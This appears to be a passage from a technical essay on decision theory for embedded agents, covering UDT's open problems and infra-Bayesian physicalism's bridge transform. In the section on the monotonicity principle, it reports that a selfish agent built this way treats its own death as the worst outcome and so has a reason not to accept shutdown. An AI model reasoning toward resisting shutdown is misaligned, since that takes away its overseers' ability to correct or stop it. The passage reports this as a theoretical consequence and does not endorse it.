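The formula for UDT contains the condition "the agent's program computes $f$". The program computes only one mapping, so this condition is false for every other mapping, just as the condition for the untaken bill was false in the five-and-ten problem. Choosing a policy therefore doesn't remove the danger of spurious proofs, which can now be about mappings as well as outputs.

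UDT also needs an account of which other facts would change along with the mapping. Suppose the predictor runs a shorter program that usually agrees with the agent's program. If the shorter program's result would change with the agent's, paying is worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 0. If the shorter program's result would stay the same, and it predicts payment with probability $r$, paying is worth $5{,}000r-50$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000r$, so the agent should refuse. The two calculations use the same coin, payoffs and predictor's record, and differ only in their account of what follows logically.

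Demski and Garrabrant list a related open problem they call logical updatelessness. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth decimal digit of π instead of a coin flip, counting even as heads and odd as tails. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each result a probability of one half, and paying looks worth 4,950. Afterwards, it knows that the digit is odd. To act as UDT does with a coin, the agent would have to ignore that calculation. But if it ignored all its calculations, it could not work out the figure of 4,950. UDT does not specify which calculations to ignore.

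UDT agents can also do worse than a simpler agent, even when they choose the best policy available to them. Suppose two UDT agents with the same program and one agent that always defects play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, without knowing whom they face. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. A UDT agent faces its copy half the time, so its expected payoff is 1.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both UDT agents therefore cooperate, and the defector gets 5 whenever it plays. Dai discussed this case among other unsolved problems in a 2023 essay, which argued that UDT had made decision theory more puzzling than ever.

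### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has its own account of what would happen if the agent adopted a different policy. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent inside the world is usually in that position because it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

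An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that aren't weighted by how likely they are, and the agent values each policy by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose output *a* gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and *b* gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over that range values *a* at 0.65 and chooses it, while an infra-Bayesian agent values *a* at 0.4 and chooses *b*.

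The theory's update rule also keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent adds the value it had expected from that part to a running constant. In counterfactual mugging, the constant after tails is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 for the policy of paying and 0 for refusing. The tails branch adds 0.5 × (−100) = −50 to the value of paying, which makes it 4,950, the same as before the coin toss. Refusing is still worth 0, so the agent pays.

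*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first programmed infra-Bayesian agent, which handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. When every hypothesis contains a single distribution, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The paper does not test the physicalist extension of infra-Bayesianism.

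### Which computations the world runs

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, extend the theory to an agent without a fixed boundary between itself and its environment. They do this partly because agents like AIXI describe the world in terms of their own percepts. Such an agent gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that physics changes when every camera pixel turns black, because that hypothesis is short when stated in terms of percepts. The same hypothesis is long when stated in terms of physics, because it has to describe a camera.

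A physicalist hypothesis covers both what each program in some finite list returns and the state of the physical world. Here $y$ denotes a complete list of program results. Most such lists contain at least one wrong result, but the agent may not know which lists those are.

Kosoy and Appel then apply their bridge transform, which determines which programs the world runs. They count the world as running a program if the physical state depends on the program's result. For each physical state, the transform finds sets $\alpha$ of result lists that the state does not distinguish. If every list in $\alpha$ gives the same result for a program, the state depends on that result, so the world runs the program. If the lists give different results, the world does not fully run it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 article by Marcus Ogren, uses 7 × 9 as an example. If some lists in $\alpha$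 give 16 and others 42, nobody has entered the multiplication in a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

To test a proposed set, we replace the results in $y$ with any others, discard the cases in which the new list falls outside $\alpha$, and check whether the hypothesis still allows what remains. If it does for every replacement, the hypothesis permits a world that behaves the same for every list in $\alpha$.

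Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a lamp may depend on the result. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the result is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that, if the hypothesis leaves the result entirely open, this overlap is the greatest probability that the world does not run the program. If the lamp always showed the result, the overlap would be 0 and the world would certainly run the program. If the lamp did not depend on the result, the overlap would be 1.

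The transform works only if the hypothesis leaves some results open. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 considers only lists that give that result, so the lists in any set $\alpha$ all give 4, and the world appears to compute 2 + 2 everywhere. Kosoy explains in the discussion that this is why ordinary Bayesian hypotheses imply that more or less all programs are always running.

### How it values a policy

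The agent's own program, $G$, is on the list of programs, and a policy $\pi$ is a proposal for what $G$ returns. The agent values $\pi$ as follows.

1. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis.
2. From the resulting set, it keeps the distributions in which $G$ returns what $\pi$ prescribes.
3. It finds the highest expected loss among them.
4. It averages these worst cases over its hypotheses, using their prior weights, and chooses the policy with the lowest average.

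In symbols, with $w_i$ for the weight of hypothesis $i$ and $B_i^\pi$ for the distributions that survive the second step,

$$\mathrm{loss}(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\max_{\theta\in B_i^\pi}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(L(y,\alpha)\big)$$

The loss depends on what programs return and which of them the world runs. Physical states affect the loss only through those facts. For a selfish agent, the relevant program is $G$. Winning money, for example, matters because the world then runs $G$ on a history in which the agent has the money.

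In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis leaves the result of $G$ open and ties the contents of the closed box to that result. For each policy, the agent keeps the distributions that match it. This gives the same values as conditioning did, so the agent takes one box. Because it selects distributions from a set instead of dividing by the probability of an output, it needs no probability for its own choice, and zero over zero cannot arise.

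A different problem arises if a hypothesis rules out a policy. No positive probability is left after the second step, so the policy's expected loss is 0, as though it led to paradise. Kosoy calls this "Nirvana". An agent certain that it will take both boxes would therefore rate one-boxing as perfect. The chicken rule similarly makes an agent prefer outputs that it has proved it won't emit. The values are sensible only if the hypothesis leaves the agent's future behaviour open.

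Kosoy and Appel also depart from UDT in the second step. UDT would require $G$ to match $\pi$ on every possible history, but Kosoy and Appel require a match only where the history could be a real memory. This means that the world has run $G$ on each earlier part of the history and $G$ returned the outputs recorded there. Suppose somebody runs a copy of the agent with a forged memory of having emitted *b* when $G$ would have emitted *a*. Under UDT, the agent has to consider what this copy does. Kosoy and Appel don't require a match on the forged history, because an agent can learn from experience only if it trusts its memory.

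The restriction still lets the agent pay in counterfactual mugging if its loss tracks the money. The agent's real history before the flip is the same whichever way the coin lands, so $\pi$ fixes what $G$ returns on tails even if the coin lands heads. Paying is then worth 4,950 in the worst case. The result is less clear for a selfish agent, because a copy that the predictor simulates also counts as the agent. Kosoy and Appel leave such cases to later work.

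They prove that their method agrees with ordinary infra-Bayesian valuation when the world has a clear boundary between agent and environment and the environment responds only to outputs the agent actually emits. The two also agree for agents with access to a computer, provided that the other computations are independent of the agent's.

Like Orseau and Ring, they can also score a program. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. If one random policy in a million does at least as well, the score is about 20, using base-2 logarithms. They see no obvious physicalist version of AIXI, since the score is undefined for an uncomputable agent and can never be infinite.

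### The cost of never ruling a program out

The original bridge transform can show that the world runs a program but can never show that it does not, because a closer look at the physical state might reveal that the program is running. Suppose an agent using worst-case valuation assigns a loss of 0.9 if the world runs a simulation of severe suffering and 0.5 if it does not. A hypothesis in which the simulation seems absent still allows that it is running, so the worst case is 0.9 either way and the agent has no reason to prevent the simulation.

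In effect, the agent can only have preferences under which it is never worse for the world to run more programs. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Under it, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, and an extra copy of itself never does harm. They note that this gives such an agent a reason not to accept shutdown. Humans, by contrast, can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider several explanations for this difference, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that the odd consequences are correct.

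Ogren presents a revised transform, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the principle. It starts from those descriptions allowed by the original transform in which the world distinguishes as few result lists as possible. Roughly, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. An agent can then prefer that the world not run some program, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy alone.

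The revision has a drawback when a program has two possible results but there is only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the result, the revised transform implies that the world does not run the program. If the hypothesis is then narrowed to one result, the transform implies that the world does run it, so extra information has introduced a possibility that the agent had excluded. The original transform avoids this problem because it includes both cases from the start. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to make learning harder.

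### Learning, and the same digit twice

Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, meaning limits on how much they lose compared with the best policy. Kosoy and Appel describe their rule about real memories as tentative, since the only result they have to support it is that the rule depends solely on what a policy does on possible inputs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to quantum physics but also calls it somewhat tentative.

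Part of the gap comes from infra-Bayesianism itself. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example much like Hutter's for AIXI, in which the agent cannot undo its first output. It concludes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory explains well how to act when such traps are possible.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose results come from a set of distributions. The agent has to learn this set, whereas in related work on online learning, the agent is given the set.

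Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents. It focuses on learning what programs return by running them, and sets aside learning about the physical world, where traps may exist. The definition also suggests an answer to counterfactual mugging with digits of π. The agent pays if the predictor uses a new digit each round, but if the digit is always the same, the agent eventually acts on what it has calculated and refuses to pay. Kosoy has not yet worked out exactly what makes a digit count as new, or when such an agent's behaviour approaches that of an updateless one.
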